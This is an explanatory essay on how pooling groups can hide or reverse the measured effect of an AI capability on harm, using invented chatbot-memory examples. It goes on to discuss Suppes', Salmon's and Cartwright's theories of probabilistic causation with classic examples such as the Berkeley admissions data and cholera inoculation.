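# How the measured effect of an AI capability on harm depends on the population: reference classes, pooled evaluations and probabilistic causation

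## How group rates combine into a pooled rate

To measure the effect of an AI capability on harm, evaluators compare how often harm occurs among people who have the capability and among people who don't. A capability is anything an AI system can do for its users, such as remembering their past conversations, searching the web or writing working code. Harm can be any bad outcome that can be counted. Both rates depend on which people are included. People respond differently to the same tool, so a capability can raise the rate of harm in one group of users and lower it in another, and an evaluator who pools the two groups may find no effect.

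Statisticians were discussing the problem with pooling long before AI. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) traces the discussion back to papers by Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903. Philosophers came to the problem through the idea that a cause makes its effect more likely, which leaves open the population in which it does so. Patrick Suppes judged causes against background information, and later writers disagreed over whether a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every group or only on average over some population. Evaluators of AI systems face a practical version of this question whenever they use a test on a few hundred people to estimate effects on millions of users. The arithmetic is the same in all these cases and requires only weighted averages.

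### Rates, reference classes and weights

A harm rate is the number of cases in which the harm occurred divided by the total number of cases, which may be users, conversations or test runs. The cases counted in the total are the reference class. A rate means little without its reference class, because "16 per 1,000" could describe every adult with an account or only the people who log in after midnight. A harm rate can be written as a conditional probability. P(H | C) is the probability of harm H given the capability C, and P(H | C, G) is the probability of harm given both the capability and membership of group G. Each extra condition after the bar narrows the reference class.

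AI testing often involves two reference classes. The evaluation population is the people, prompts, models or set-ups that a test sampled. The deployment population is the people who use the released system and what they use it for. If a company tests a chatbot on paid adult volunteers and then releases it to everybody, including lonely teenagers, it knows a rate in its evaluation population but needs the rate in its deployment population.

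Now split a population into groups. The pooled rate, meaning one rate computed over all the groups together, is a weighted average of the group rates, in which each group counts in proportion to its share. This is the law of total probability. For two groups it looks like this:

P(H | C) = P(H | C, G) × P(G | C) + P(H | C, not G) × P(not G | C)

P(H | not C) = P(H | not C, G) × P(G | not C) + P(H | not C, not G) × P(not G | not C)

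The top line is the pooled harm rate among people with the capability. It equals the harm rate among those in group G, multiplied by group G's share of everyone with the capability, plus the same product for those outside group G. The bottom line is the same calculation for people without the capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) builds its analysis on a pair of equations like these. The analysis depends mainly on the fact that group G's share of people with the capability can differ from its share of people without it.

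So pooling can mislead in two ways. Groups may respond in opposite directions, and the responses cancel out. Or every group may respond in the same direction, but the mix of people differs so much between the two sides of the comparison that the pooled result points the other way.

### Cancellation

In an invented example, a company adds long-term memory to its chatbot and counts how many users per 1,000 suffer a certain kind of harm within a year. Among socially isolated users, the figure is 40 without memory and 60 with it. Among all other users, it is 10 without memory and 5 with it. Isolated users make up 20% of both the group with memory and the group without it.

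| Invented example 1 | Share of users | Harms per 1,000 without memory | Harms per 1,000 with memory | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated users | 20% | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Other users | 80% | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Pooled | 100% | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Out of 10,000 users without the memory feature, 80 isolated users and 80 others come to harm. Out of 10,000 users with it, 120 isolated users and 40 others do. Both totals are 160, so an evaluator who looks only at totals will report that memory makes no difference.

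The last column shows the group effects. A group effect is the change in the harm rate that the capability causes within one group. The two here are opposite effects, because one is positive and the other negative. The average effect is the mean of the group effects, weighted by each group's share of a stated population, and here it is zero. Isolation is a risk factor, meaning that it is associated with a higher rate of harm (40 against 10, even without the capability). It is also an effect modifier, meaning that the size or direction of the capability's effect depends on it.

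If p is the share of isolated users, the average effect is 20p − 5(1 − p), or 25p − 5, which is zero only when p is 20%. With 10% isolated users, memory lowers the pooled rate from 13 to 10.5, an effect of −2.5, and looks like a safety feature. With 50%, it raises the rate from 25 to 32.5, an effect of +7.5. The chatbot and each group's response to it are the same in both cases. If the evaluation population has 10% isolated users and the deployment population has 50%, the company will report that memory reduces harm, although it increases harm in deployment.

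The pooled effect is exactly zero only by coincidence, but it is close to zero over a range of shares. At a share of 18% the effect is −0.5 per 1,000, and at 22% it is +0.5. By the usual rule of thumb for sample sizes, a trial would need about a million users in each arm to reliably distinguish either effect from zero.

A reader who knows both group effects can calculate the pooled effect for any other mix of users. The pooled zero alone isn't enough for this, because infinitely many pairs of group effects average to zero, including the pair in which the feature has no effect on either group.

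### Association reversal

In another invented example, memory raises harm in both groups, from 40 to 50 per 1,000 among isolated users and from 5 to 10 per 1,000 among the others. This time users decide whether to switch the feature on, and isolated users mostly leave it off. They make up 10% of users with memory on and 60% of users with it off.

| Invented example 2 | Harms per 1,000 without memory | Harms per 1,000 with memory | Share of those without | Share of those with |
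|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated users | 40 | 50 | 60% | 10% |
| Other users | 5 | 10 | 40% | 90% |
| Pooled | 26 | 14 | 100% | 100% |

The pooled rate with memory is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Without memory it is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 5 = 26. Memory increases harm in both groups, but the pooled harm rate with memory is only slightly more than half the rate without it.

The misleading difference of −12 is the sum of two parts. If the people who have memory had gone without it, their rate would have been 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5, so the feature itself accounts for an increase of 5.5. The remaining −17.5 is the gap between 8.5 and 26, which exists because the people who switched memory on were safer to begin with. This difference in mix is larger than the effect of memory and has the opposite sign, so the pooled difference is negative.

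An association reversal occurs when an association has the same direction in every group but disappears or reverses in the pooled data. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) credits the statistician Colin Blyth with the 1972 explanation that the two pooled rates are weighted averages with different weights. In the invented case, the weights differ because isolation is a confounder, a factor that distorts the comparison by influencing both exposure to the capability and the harm. Isolation also raised the risk of harm in the first example, but it was not a confounder there because isolated users were equally common on both sides of the comparison.

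The statisticians Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, give a medical example with 80 patients. Half of the 40 treated patients recover, compared with 40% of the 40 controls, so the treatment looks ten percentage points better. Yet among both the men and the women, the recovery rate is ten points higher for the controls. The pooled rates reverse the result because most of the men got the treatment, most of the women didn't, and women recovered far less often than men. To explain the uneven assignment, they imagine a doctor who distrusted the treatment and was reluctant to give it to the patients with poorer prospects.

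The imbalance needed for a reversal depends on the rates. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle*, show that, with two groups, a reversal requires both rates of one group to lie below both rates of the other. The invented rates meet this condition, with 5 and 10 for the other users and 40 and 50 for the isolated ones. If memory had raised the other users' harm rate from 5 to 45 instead, no mix of people could have hidden the increase. Every rate with memory (45 and 50) would exceed every rate without it (5 and 40), and a weighted average can't leave the range of the numbers it averages.

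Given the right ordering, a fairly modest imbalance will do. With isolated users at 10% of the people who have memory, the invented comparison turns round as soon as they exceed about 26% of the people who lack it. (Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan add that the group's share must be above one half on one side and below one half on the other. That is too strict: shares of 10% and 30% give pooled rates of 14 and 15.5, which is still a reversal.)

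### What random assignment can and cannot fix

Lindley and Novick also prove a condition on the grouping factor, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states as a theorem and credits to them and to a later paper by Mittal. If the pooled figures show a positive association between treatment and recovery but neither group does, then the grouping factor must be positively associated with both treatment and recovery, or negatively associated with both. The invented example is the same case with the signs reversed, since isolated users have more harm and are less likely to have the feature. It follows that if isolated users are equally common among people with and without the capability, splitting the data by isolation cannot produce a reversal, however large the difference in risk between the groups.

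Random assignment removes the link between being isolated and having memory. If the company tosses a coin for each user to decide who gets memory, isolated users will make up the same fraction, q, of both groups, apart from chance variation. In the second example, the pooled effect is then 10q + 5(1 − q), or 5 + 5q. This lies between +5 and +10 for any q, so pooling no longer reverses the effect and the harm is visible.

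According to Pearl, an action that raises the probability of an outcome in every subpopulation must also raise it in the whole population, provided that the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subpopulations. This condition matters for AI products because a chatbot that makes people isolated would change the relative sizes of the isolated and non-isolated groups. Isolation would then be a mediator, a factor through which the capability produces part of its effect.

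Randomisation doesn't stop opposite group effects from cancelling out. In the first example, isolated users already made up 20% of both sides, as they would have under random assignment, and the pooled effect was still zero. Zero was the correct average effect of memory on this population. Randomisation makes the two sides alike, but it doesn't change the effect within each group or the mix of people who join the trial. To find opposite effects, an evaluator has to record each user's group and compare within groups, which takes a larger sample than the pooled comparison.

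Randomisation also protects comparisons only within the pool that was randomised. Suppose two teams each run a randomised trial of the invented memory feature from the second example. One recruits isolated users, giving memory to 100 and withholding it from 600. The other recruits everyone else, giving memory to 900 and withholding it from 400. Apart from sampling noise, each trial finds that memory increases harm. But if the raw counts are combined, the expected totals are 14 harmed out of 1,000 with memory and 26 out of 1,000 without, so memory appears to reduce harm. The effect reverses because the two trials assigned memory at different rates. For this reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a proper meta-analysis (a statistical summary of several studies) computes the effect within each study and then averages the effects, instead of pooling the patients. The same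 caution applies to merging runs from several AI test suites.

The examples so far have used differences between rates. When each group makes up the same share of cases with and without the capability, the pooled difference always lies between the smallest and largest group differences. A pooled odds ratio can fall outside the range of the group odds ratios, even with equal shares. The odds of harm are the number of cases with harm divided by the number without, and an odds ratio divides the odds with the capability by the odds without it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's failure rate rises from 20% to 50% on one half of a test and from 50% to 80% on the other half. The odds ratio is 4 on each half. Pooled, failures rise from 35% to 65%, and the odds ratio is about 3.4, although the difference is 30 points on each half and in the pooled data. The Stanford Encyclopedia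 of Philosophy cites an example by Sander Greenland in which pooling cuts an odds ratio in half. The discrepancy nearly disappears when the harm is rare in every group, but failures on AI benchmarks are often common.

### Which of these is "Simpson's paradox"?

Writers disagree about what the name "Simpson's paradox" covers, which causes confusion. The statistician Edward Simpson distinguished cancellation from a second case. In *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* (1951), he first recalls a textbook example of cancellation by Maurice Kendall, in which two attributes are positively associated in one class and negatively associated in another, and look independent overall. He then constructs what he calls "a more curious case", in which 8 of every 13 treated men survive, against 4 of every 7 untreated men, and 12 of every 27 treated women survive, against 2 of every 5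 untreated women. Treatment goes with better survival in both sexes, but the association disappears when the sexes are pooled, because half of the treated and half of the untreated survive.

Some current research still uses the term broadly. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) presents an algorithm that searches data for misleading aggregates, and it describes two causal structures behind what it calls Simpson's paradox. The first is confounder imbalance, illustrated by a job-training programme whose participants earned less than non-participants overall, but more both among Black people and among everyone else. This happened because Black people had lower incomes to start with and joined the programme in greater numbers. The second is heterogeneous effects, where the third variable is not a confounder but the effect differs between subgroups, matching the direction of the aggregate in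 some and opposing it in others. Under this usage, opposite effects that mask each other in an average could also count as Simpson's paradox.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the name "Simpson's paradox" for cases where the relationship reverses in every subpopulation, and warns against confusing these with cases where an effect merely varies by group. Pearl defines the paradox the same way. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) also requires the relationship to reverse, or at least disappear, at every value of the third variable.

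The narrow usage of "Simpson's paradox" is better because reversal and cancellation need different remedies. An evaluator can fix a reversal by randomising or comparing like with like, and the pooled result will then agree with the groups. With cancellation, the evaluator can still see no pooled effect even if the two sides of the comparison are perfectly balanced. Anyone who reads the first invented example as Simpson's paradox may therefore wrongly conclude that a randomised trial would have resolved it.

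### How often reversals arise

Several researchers have tried to estimate how common association reversals are by generating data at random. The simplest data set has eight cells, one for each combination of harm or no harm, capability or no capability, and membership of one group or the other. Pavlides and Perlman drew the eight cell probabilities at random, with every possible table equally likely, and found reversals in 1 in 60 tables. According to *Association and Simpson conversion in 2 × 2 × 2 contingency tables* (2018), Pavlides and Perlman's paper includes a proof of this figure by Hadjicostas.

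That number depends heavily on what "at random" means. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan compare three distributions. If all tables are equally likely, about 1.66% show a reversal. Under the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that favours more lopsided tables, the figure is 2.67%. Under their preferred distribution, which favours lopsided tables even more and puts most of the probability in a few cells, it is 4.29%. They find this reassuring because decisions based on pooled figures will often be reasonable, though reversals remain common enough to matter. The results also allow a more cautious reading, since changing only the assumed distribution changed the estimate by a factor of about two and a half.

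Real data sets aren't random draws. People choose whether to use a product for reasons tied to their risk, and a reversal needs that kind of link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that researchers can divide real data along many different lines, so a low chance of reversal for one grouping is weak evidence that no grouping will produce one. Counts of reversals in real data can also include duplicates. In the real data sets that Yang and colleagues searched, between 20.3% and 47.8% of the reversals were redundant, meaning that they repeated the same pattern under a different label.

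These estimates cover only reversals, so a figure of 1 in 60 does not mean that pooling is nearly always safe. On the same equally likely random tables, the two groups have associations of opposite sign half the time, because within each group a positive association is as likely as a negative one, and the groups are independent. Neither figure is a forecast for real AI capabilities.

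## Suppes: a cause is judged against background information

If memory raises harm among isolated users but leaves the pooled rate unchanged, somebody has to decide which rate the claim "memory causes harm" is about before judging whether it is true. Arithmetic can't settle that choice. Patrick Suppes, a philosopher at Stanford University, gave one of the first systematic answers in his monograph *A Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1970). He held that a causal claim begins with an association and stands until somebody uses earlier information to explain the association away, so the verdict can change with the information.

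Suppes began with how people ordinarily talk about causes. In *Suppes' Probabilistic Theory of Causality and Causal Inference in Economics*, Reiss gives the example that people say thunder frightened a man without implying that it frightens him every time. Suppes argued that people talk about causes even though they rarely know all the factors that affect an outcome. He concluded that a theory of causes needs probabilities instead of laws without exceptions.

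### Prima facie, spurious and genuine causes

Suppes (1984), in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, restates the theory in two short definitions. Write C for the suspected cause and E for the effect. C is a prima facie cause of E ("prima facie" means "at first sight") if C happens earlier than E and

P(E | C) > P(E)

His example is a set of 818 cases from a 1915 study of cholera inoculation by Greenwood and Yule.

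| | Escaped cholera | Caught cholera | Total | Share who escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculated | 276 | 3 | 279 | 98.9% |
| Not inoculated | 473 | 66 | 539 | 87.8% |
| Everyone | 749 | 69 | 818 | 91.6% |

Since 98.9% is more than 91.6%, inoculation is a prima facie cause of escaping cholera. (Suppes prints the overall rate as 0.912, but 749/818 is 0.916. The slip doesn't affect his conclusion.)

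The definition compares inoculated people with everyone, including themselves. Comparing them with uninoculated people always gives a difference in the same direction, because the overall rate lies between the two group rates. But the gap is larger, at 11.2 percentage points against the uninoculated and 7.4 points against everyone. The 7.4-point gap would shrink if more people were inoculated, even if the inoculation worked just as well.

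An earlier event can raise the probability of a later one without causing it. Suppes (1982), in *Problems of Causal Analysis in the Social Sciences*, gives the standard example of a barometer that falls before a storm. To exclude such cases, he divides the earlier circumstances into a partition, a set of cells such that every case belongs to exactly one. C is a spurious cause of E if it is a prima facie cause of E and there is a partition of earlier events, K1 to Kn, such that

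P(E | C, Ki) = P(E | Ki) for every cell Ki

In words, once you know which cell a case belongs to, learning that C happened doesn't change the probability of E. In the barometer example, the cells are states of the atmosphere. A genuine cause is a prima facie cause that isn't spurious.

Even in the cholera figures, inoculation could be a spurious cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 97% of the inoculated people and 40% of the others had clean water. Suppose also that 99.5% of people with clean water and 80% of people without it escaped cholera, whether or not they were inoculated. The escape rates would then be 98.9% for the inoculated and 87.8% for the others, as in the table, although the inoculation did nothing.

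Suppes thought that perhaps most scientific studies of causes are tentative in this way. He describes a study of 8,278 Norwegian men that counted 19 lung cancers, 14 of them among the 2,642 men who ate little vitamin A. The rate was 5.3 cases per 1,000 in that group and 2.3 per 1,000 in the whole sample, so low intake is a prima facie cause of lung cancer. He still considered the results too fragile to justify advising heavy smokers to eat carrots.

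### What the verdict is relative to

Whether a cause is spurious depends on which partitions people are allowed to use. A forecaster who has the concept of atmospheric pressure can show that the barometer is a spurious cause of the storm, but somebody without that concept may not be able to. In his 1982 article, Suppes therefore defines genuine causes relative to a set of concepts and denies that there is an absolute notion of genuine cause. According to Reiss, Suppes had always judged causes within a conceptual framework, which might come from a scientific theory or a particular experiment.

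Suppes takes an example of a framework from his work on learning. In the experiments, two people each responded on every trial and then received a reinforcement, such as a signal about which response was correct. The reinforcement could depend on what the other person had done, so one person's response was a prima facie cause of the other's later response. Suppes reports a proof that this cause is spurious and that only the earlier reinforcements are genuine causes. The proof assumes the axioms of his learning theory, so it gives someone who rejects them no reason to accept its conclusion.

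A set of beliefs can also serve as the background. Suppes called himself a "near Bayesian", meaning that he treated probabilities as degrees of belief that people should revise as they learn more. Two people with different information can then assign different probabilities to the same event and disagree about its prima facie causes without either making a mistake in reasoning.

The appropriate background also depends on how deep an explanation people want. *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time* (Suppes, 1988) gives an example from medicine. A doctor making a diagnosis starts with symptoms such as a high temperature and then looks for the "real" cause, perhaps a bacterium. A molecular biologist also wants to know how the bacterium acts on the cells.

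Suppes had two reasons for making causes relative to background information. One was that analysts can always divide their data further. His example was the graduate admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell published in 1975. In the university as a whole, being male was a prima facie cause of admission. Within most departments, however, men had no advantage, and women had a very slight one. The overall gap arose because women often applied to departments that rejected many applicants of either sex.

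Most discussions of Berkeley stop there, but Suppes asked what a comparison of only the borderline applicants in each department would show. The women might have been more able than the men on average and still have faced bias at the borderline. As far as he knew, nobody had checked. Insurers face the same problem when they choose which variables should determine a premium, and they need explicit rules about when to stop adding them. Suppes saw no final stopping point in the data, so he doubted Nancy Cartwright's proposal to judge a cause only among cases that are otherwise causally alike.

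Suppes's use of the Berkeley data conflicts with his own definition, which requires the partition to come before the suspected cause, but applicants have a sex long before they choose a department. He acknowledges that he is ignoring temporal order in his remarks on Simpson's paradox. If we restore the order, another definition in his 1970 monograph applies. Spohn (1983) explains in *Probabilistic causality* that a prima facie cause is indirect if it makes no further difference within any cell of a partition that comes between cause and effect. In his example, a central bank raises its interest rate, the amount of money in circulation falls, and then inflation falls.

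If the choice of department accounted for the whole gap in admissions, being male would be an indirect cause of admission, and the department would be a mediator. Suppes' verdict still holds if the suspected cause is the committee's knowledge of an applicant's sex, because the committee learns this after the applicant has chosen a department. The first reading is about whether being male helps a person get into Berkeley, and the second is about whether committees favour men.

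Suppes' other reason is that, if any partition is allowed, people can make almost any cause spurious after seeing the results. He doesn't give a worked example, but we can build one from the cholera table by listing the names of the 749 people who escaped. They had these names before the inoculations, so having one of the listed names is a fact about a person that predates inoculation. Whether or not they were inoculated, everyone on the list escaped and everyone off it caught cholera. Inoculation makes no difference within either cell, so this partition makes it a spurious cause. The method works whenever both cells contain some inoculated people, and here 276 inoculated people are on the list and 3 are off it.

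Suppes writes that statisticians would consider it a scandal to construct such a list after looking at the data. But he doesn't want to forbid looking, because data that don't fit a theory are one of the best sources of new hypotheses. An analyst who finds a suggestive grouping this way should test it on new data. Suppes proposes to exclude the artificial groupings by fixing the set of concepts from which partitions may be built.

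Some such restriction is unavoidable, because Suppes and Mario Zanotti proved that, for any set of yes-or-no variables with a joint probability distribution, one can construct a common cause that removes all the associations between them. The existence of a partition that removes an association is therefore no evidence that the association is spurious. The partition has to use concepts that people had some independent reason to take seriously. Suppes gives no general rule for choosing these concepts, so two evaluators who allow different groupings can reach opposite verdicts that are both correct by his definition.

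### Reversals and opposite effects

Suppes describes Simpson's paradox as "a procedure for showing that a prima facie cause is a spurious cause". This is true when the association vanishes in every cell, as with the barometer, but not when it reverses, because the definition of a spurious cause requires the effect to be equally probable with and without the cause in each cell.

In the invented case of association reversal, the pooled harm rate was higher without memory, so going without memory was a prima facie cause of harm. Within each group, though, the rate was lower without memory. Because the rates with and without memory still differ in both groups, dividing users by isolation doesn't make the cause spurious. If no other permitted partition does so either, going without memory is a genuine cause of harm by Suppes' definition, even though it lowers the harm rate in both groups.

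The Berkeley data fit the definition more closely, though still only approximately, because the differences within most departments were small. Simpson's own example doesn't fit it. The association between treatment and survival disappeared in his pooled data, so the treatment wasn't even a prima facie cause of survival.

The 1970 definitions don't help with reversals. In the monograph, Suppes gave two definitions of a spurious cause and, according to Spohn, never decided between them. One was the partition definition that he kept in 1984. The other requires only a single earlier event K, for which

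P(E | C, K) = P(E | K) and P(E | C, K) ≥ P(E | C)

This definition also requires an equality that neither group in the invented reversal satisfies. A simple repair would be to replace the equals sign in the partition definition with "less than or equal to". A prima facie cause would then be spurious if it did not raise the probability of the effect in any cell, whether the association vanished or reversed.

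The two definitions can disagree when a factor matters in only some cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition* describes a system that starts in state B or not-B with equal probability. It may later enter state C, and then the effect E may occur. Overall, E has a probability of 0.5 after C and 0.3 otherwise. If the system started in B, the probability of E is 0.5 with or without C, so C is spurious by the single-event definition. But the example's figures imply that if the system started in not-B, the probability of E is 0.5 with C and only about 0.17 without it. C is therefore not spurious by the partition definition when the partition is B and not-B.

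The partition definition is better for evaluating harm. With the single-event definition, a capability that harmed most users could count as a spurious cause because of one high-risk group in which it made no difference. Salmon, in *Probabilistic Causality*, also thinks the partition definition is probably preferable.

Neither definition deals well with opposite effects. In the invented cancellation example, the effects offset each other and leave the pooled harm rate unchanged. P(H | C) equals P(H), so memory is not a prima facie cause of harm or of avoiding harm in this population. Spurious and genuine causes must both be prima facie causes, so memory is neither. Among isolated users alone, memory is a prima facie cause of harm. If isolated users made up half of the population, memory would be a prima facie cause of harm in the pooled data too. Dividing users by isolation would not make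 it a spurious cause, because memory changes the harm rate in both groups. Relative to that division, memory would be a genuine cause of harm, even though it protected the other half of the users.

Suppes' definitions therefore don't require a cause to act in the same direction in every group. Raising the probability of the effect in the pooled population is enough, unless some permitted partition removes the difference in every cell.

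Spohn thinks Suppes was wrong to assume that only prima facie causes can be causes. In his invented example, patients with a certain neurosis recover in about the same time with or without psychoanalysis. But psychoanalysis slows recovery among rich patients and speeds it up among poor ones, so it has an influence that doesn't show in the pooled figures. Reiss raises a similar objection about a cause that works along two routes, one raising the probability of the effect and the other lowering it. If the two routes cancel out, the cause isn't a prima facie cause, so Suppes' theory excludes it by definition.

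Spohn proposes to judge a cause against everything else that actually happened before the effect. If Z stands for that whole history, C is a direct cause of E when both occurred, C came first, and P(E | C, Z) is greater than P(E | Z). The history includes each patient's income, so the cause is judged separately for rich and poor patients. Adding one earlier event to the background may make a cause look spurious, adding another may make it look genuine again, and this is certain to end only when there are no more events to add. The full history resembles the final stopping point that Suppes rejected, but it includes only events from a probability space that the analyst has fixed in advance, so Spohn's judgments are also relative to a choice of concepts.

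Suppes could reply that an evaluator using his theory will find the hidden effects once they look at rich and poor patients separately. But his method starts from an association, and the pooled data show none when opposite effects cancel out. The evaluator therefore needs some other reason to suspect that income matters.

### From general rates to individual cases

Germund Hesslow, who criticised probabilistic theories of causation in papers from 1976 and 1981, raised a different objection. It concerns the difference between general causal claims, such as that inoculation prevents cholera, and claims about individual cases, such as that inoculation saved a particular person. Hesslow argued that if all general causal relations are statistical, we must either "accept invalid inferences or refrain from talking about individual causation at all". The objection matters for Suppes because his 1970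 theory, as Hitchcock (1993) reads it, seems neutral between the two kinds of claim.

Suppes agrees that nobody can logically deduce an individual cause from a general rate, but he doesn't think anybody needs to. The average life expectancy of 45-year-old American men is a reasonable estimate for a man about whom nothing else is known. Anyone who learns about his health, his ancestors and his job should revise the estimate. Similarly, people who see heavy clouds and know that the air pressure has dropped will expect rain, even though neither sign guarantees it. Suppes says that such inferences under uncertainty take judgement because there is no algorithm for them.

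The cholera table shows that a general rate can tell us something useful about an individual. If the inoculated and uninoculated people were otherwise alike, inoculating all 539 uninoculated people would have reduced the cases among them from 66 to about 6, so at least 60 of the 66 who fell ill would have escaped. The table does not show which 60, but on the same assumption, the probability that inoculation would have helped any one of the 66 is at least 0.9.

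Hesslow also argued that doctors presuppose determinism when they reason about individuals. In his example, a patient named Jones has a universally fatal disease, takes a new medicine and recovers. We rule out other explanations and credit the medicine. Suppes replies that almost no disease is universally fatal. Some untreated patients recover from pneumonia, for example. Doctors therefore usually have to credit a medicine on weaker evidence, and they can do that without assuming determinism.

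### Causes that lower the probability of their effects

Salmon attacks the assumption that a cause always raises the probability of its effect. He starts from an example by Deborah Rosen, which Suppes discussed in 1970. A golfer's ball hits a tree branch and bounces into the hole for a birdie, one stroke under par. Hitting a branch normally makes a birdie less likely, but this ball goes in because it hit the branch.

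Rosen defended Suppes in 1978 by arguing that the description is too coarse. If we specify the angle and force with which the ball hit the branch, a birdie becomes likely. Hesslow had suggested that contraceptive pills might cause thrombosis while lowering its overall rate. Rosen replied in the same way, and supposed that some women have a constitution that makes the pills dangerous for them. In both cases, she looked for a narrower reference class in which the cause raises the probability of the effect.

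Salmon accepts that this often works but denies that it always does. He describes an imaginary atom that starts at its fourth energy level and loses energy in steps. It drops to level 3 with probability 3/4 or to level 2 with probability 1/4. From level 3 it goes to level 1 with probability 3/4, and from level 2 it does so with probability 1/4. The overall probability that it passes through level 1 is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 10/16, but this falls to 1/4 if it goes to level 2. If the atom goes from level 4 to level 2 and then to level 1, Salmon regards the sequence as a causal chain, although reaching level 2 made level 1 less likely. Rosen's reply can't be used here, because the atom has no further details to specify.

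Suppes concedes that he had underestimated the conflict over the golf shot. After the event, we can describe the ball as hitting the branch at just the right angle, and given that description, the probability of a birdie is close to one. Nobody could have given that description beforehand, so he accepts that probabilistic analysis is of little use for predicting the effects of such surprising causes. But he denies that the atom's sequence is causal. He points out that if reaching level 2 made level 1 extremely unlikely, we would say that the atom got to level 1 in spite of having been at level 2.

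Part of this dispute is about what a cause should be compared with. Salmon describes a card game with the same probabilities, in which a player's toss may force her to draw from a deck with few red cards. Her chance of a red card is then lower than it was before the toss, but higher than if she didn't draw at all. Both comparisons are correct, so whether drawing from that deck raises the probability of a red card depends on which one is meant. Suppes' definition always compares a cause with the average over everything that might have happened, which may not be the alternative that interests the person asking.

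Salmon's last example involves an association that Suppes' theory has trouble explaining away. A novice at pool tries to sink the 8-ball in one corner pocket, with a shot that will almost certainly send the cue ball into the other if the 8-ball drops. He sinks the 8-ball half the time, and it falls slightly before the cue ball. Its fall is therefore a prima facie cause of the cue ball's fall. It ought to be a spurious cause, since the collision between the balls makes both fall, but the association remains even when we know that the player attempted the shot. The cue ball's probability of falling is 1/2 given the attempt, and about 1 given both the attempt and the 8-ball's fall. Salmon calls this an interactive fork: a common cause produces two effects that remain associated even when we know that the cause occurred. Richard Otte's *A critique of Suppes' theory of probabilistic causality*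 (1981) also uses counterexamples and interactive forks to criticize the theory.

Suppes replies that an earlier event, the exact motion of the balls just after they collide, removes the association. Salmon considers this artificial, because the attempt and the two falls seem to contain everything important about the case. Suppes sees no reason to expect untrained common sense to supply the right partition when even Aristotle's physics couldn't have done so. If that is right, the fall of the 8-ball is a genuine cause of the fall of the cue ball relative to what an ordinary spectator can observe. It is spurious only for somebody who can describe the collision in physical terms.

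## The view that a cause must act in the same direction in every group

By Suppes' definitions, the invented memory feature can be a cause of harm with one mix of users and not with another. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Brian Skyrms proposed stricter tests, in 1979 and 1980 respectively. Under Cartwright's test, cases are grouped by all the other causes of the effect, and something counts as a cause only if it raises the probability of the effect in every group. Philosophers call this requirement contextual unanimity.

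### A cause that seems to protect

In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, Cartwright (1979) starts from the common belief that smoking causes heart disease. If smokers tend to exercise, and exercise protects the heart more than smoking damages it, smokers may have less heart disease than non-smokers. She gives no figures, but invented ones show how. Among people who exercise, 3% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers develop heart disease. Among people who don't, the figures are 12% and 10%. If 80% of smokers exercise but only 20% of non-smokers do, the pooled rates are 4.8% for smokers and 8.4% for non-smokers.

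Smoking raises the risk of heart disease in both groups, but the association reverses when the groups are pooled, so smoking is not even a prima facie cause of heart disease in this population.

Cartwright argues that in every counterexample she knows to the idea that causes raise the probability of their effects, the suspected cause is correlated with another factor that has a larger effect. In an example from Wesley Salmon, someone picks a piece of uranium or a piece of polonium at random and puts it in front of a Geiger counter. The probability of a high count of clicks is 0.9 with the polonium and 0.1 with the uranium, so it is 0.5 before the pick and falls to 0.1 if the uranium is picked. If the count is high anyway, the uranium caused it, even though picking the uranium made a high count less likely. According to Cartwright, the probability falls only because picking the uranium means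 leaving out the polonium. Adding uranium makes a high count more likely whether or not polonium is present.

### Cartwright's condition

Her remedy is to compare only cases that are alike in every other cause. In a population where everyone exercises, smoking can't be correlated with exercise. To state the condition in general, list every factor other than C that causes or prevents E. A background context records, for each factor on the list, whether it is present or absent, so a list of n factors gives 2ⁿ possible contexts. Call them K1, K2 and so on. Then C causes E if and only if

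P(E | C, Ki) > P(E | Ki) for every context Ki

If exercise is the only factor on the list, there are two contexts, and smoking passes in both.

The list leaves out any factor that C causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* illustrates the reason with smoking, tar and lung cancer. If smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, then among people who all have tar in their lungs, smokers are no more likely to get cancer than nonsmokers. Tar is a mediator, so holding it fixed would hide the effect the comparison is meant to find.

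Cartwright admits that this exception is too broad. It removes any factor that C can cause, even when the factor arose in some other way. If smoking leaves some people too breathless to exercise, exercise is removed from the list for everybody, and smoking may look protective again. The memory example has the same problem if the feature can make people isolated. An evaluator can avoid this problem by noting when each factor appeared, since isolation recorded before a user switches memory on can't be a result of using it.

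### Why the condition needs causal knowledge

Using the condition to find out whether smoking causes heart disease requires already knowing what else causes heart disease. The condition therefore doesn't define causation in terms of probability, and Cartwright thinks no such definition is possible. Two worlds could have the same probabilities and still differ in what causes what. The condition does rule out many combinations of causal claims and probabilities, and she says some sets of probabilities fit only one set of causal claims.

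The list must contain only causes because splitting the data by an irrelevant factor can create or remove an association. In Cartwright's example, the Berkeley admissions data, comparing men and women within departments weakens the charge of discrimination because applying to an oversubscribed department makes rejection more likely. If sorting the applicants by roller-skating ability had removed the gap, nobody would have accepted that as a defence. Her rule also excludes the factor of being on a list of people who escaped cholera, because being put on such a list afterwards doesn't protect anyone. Suppes relied on a fixed set of concepts, but Cartwright relies on what actually causes the effect, which she thinks doesn't depend on anyone's concepts or interests.

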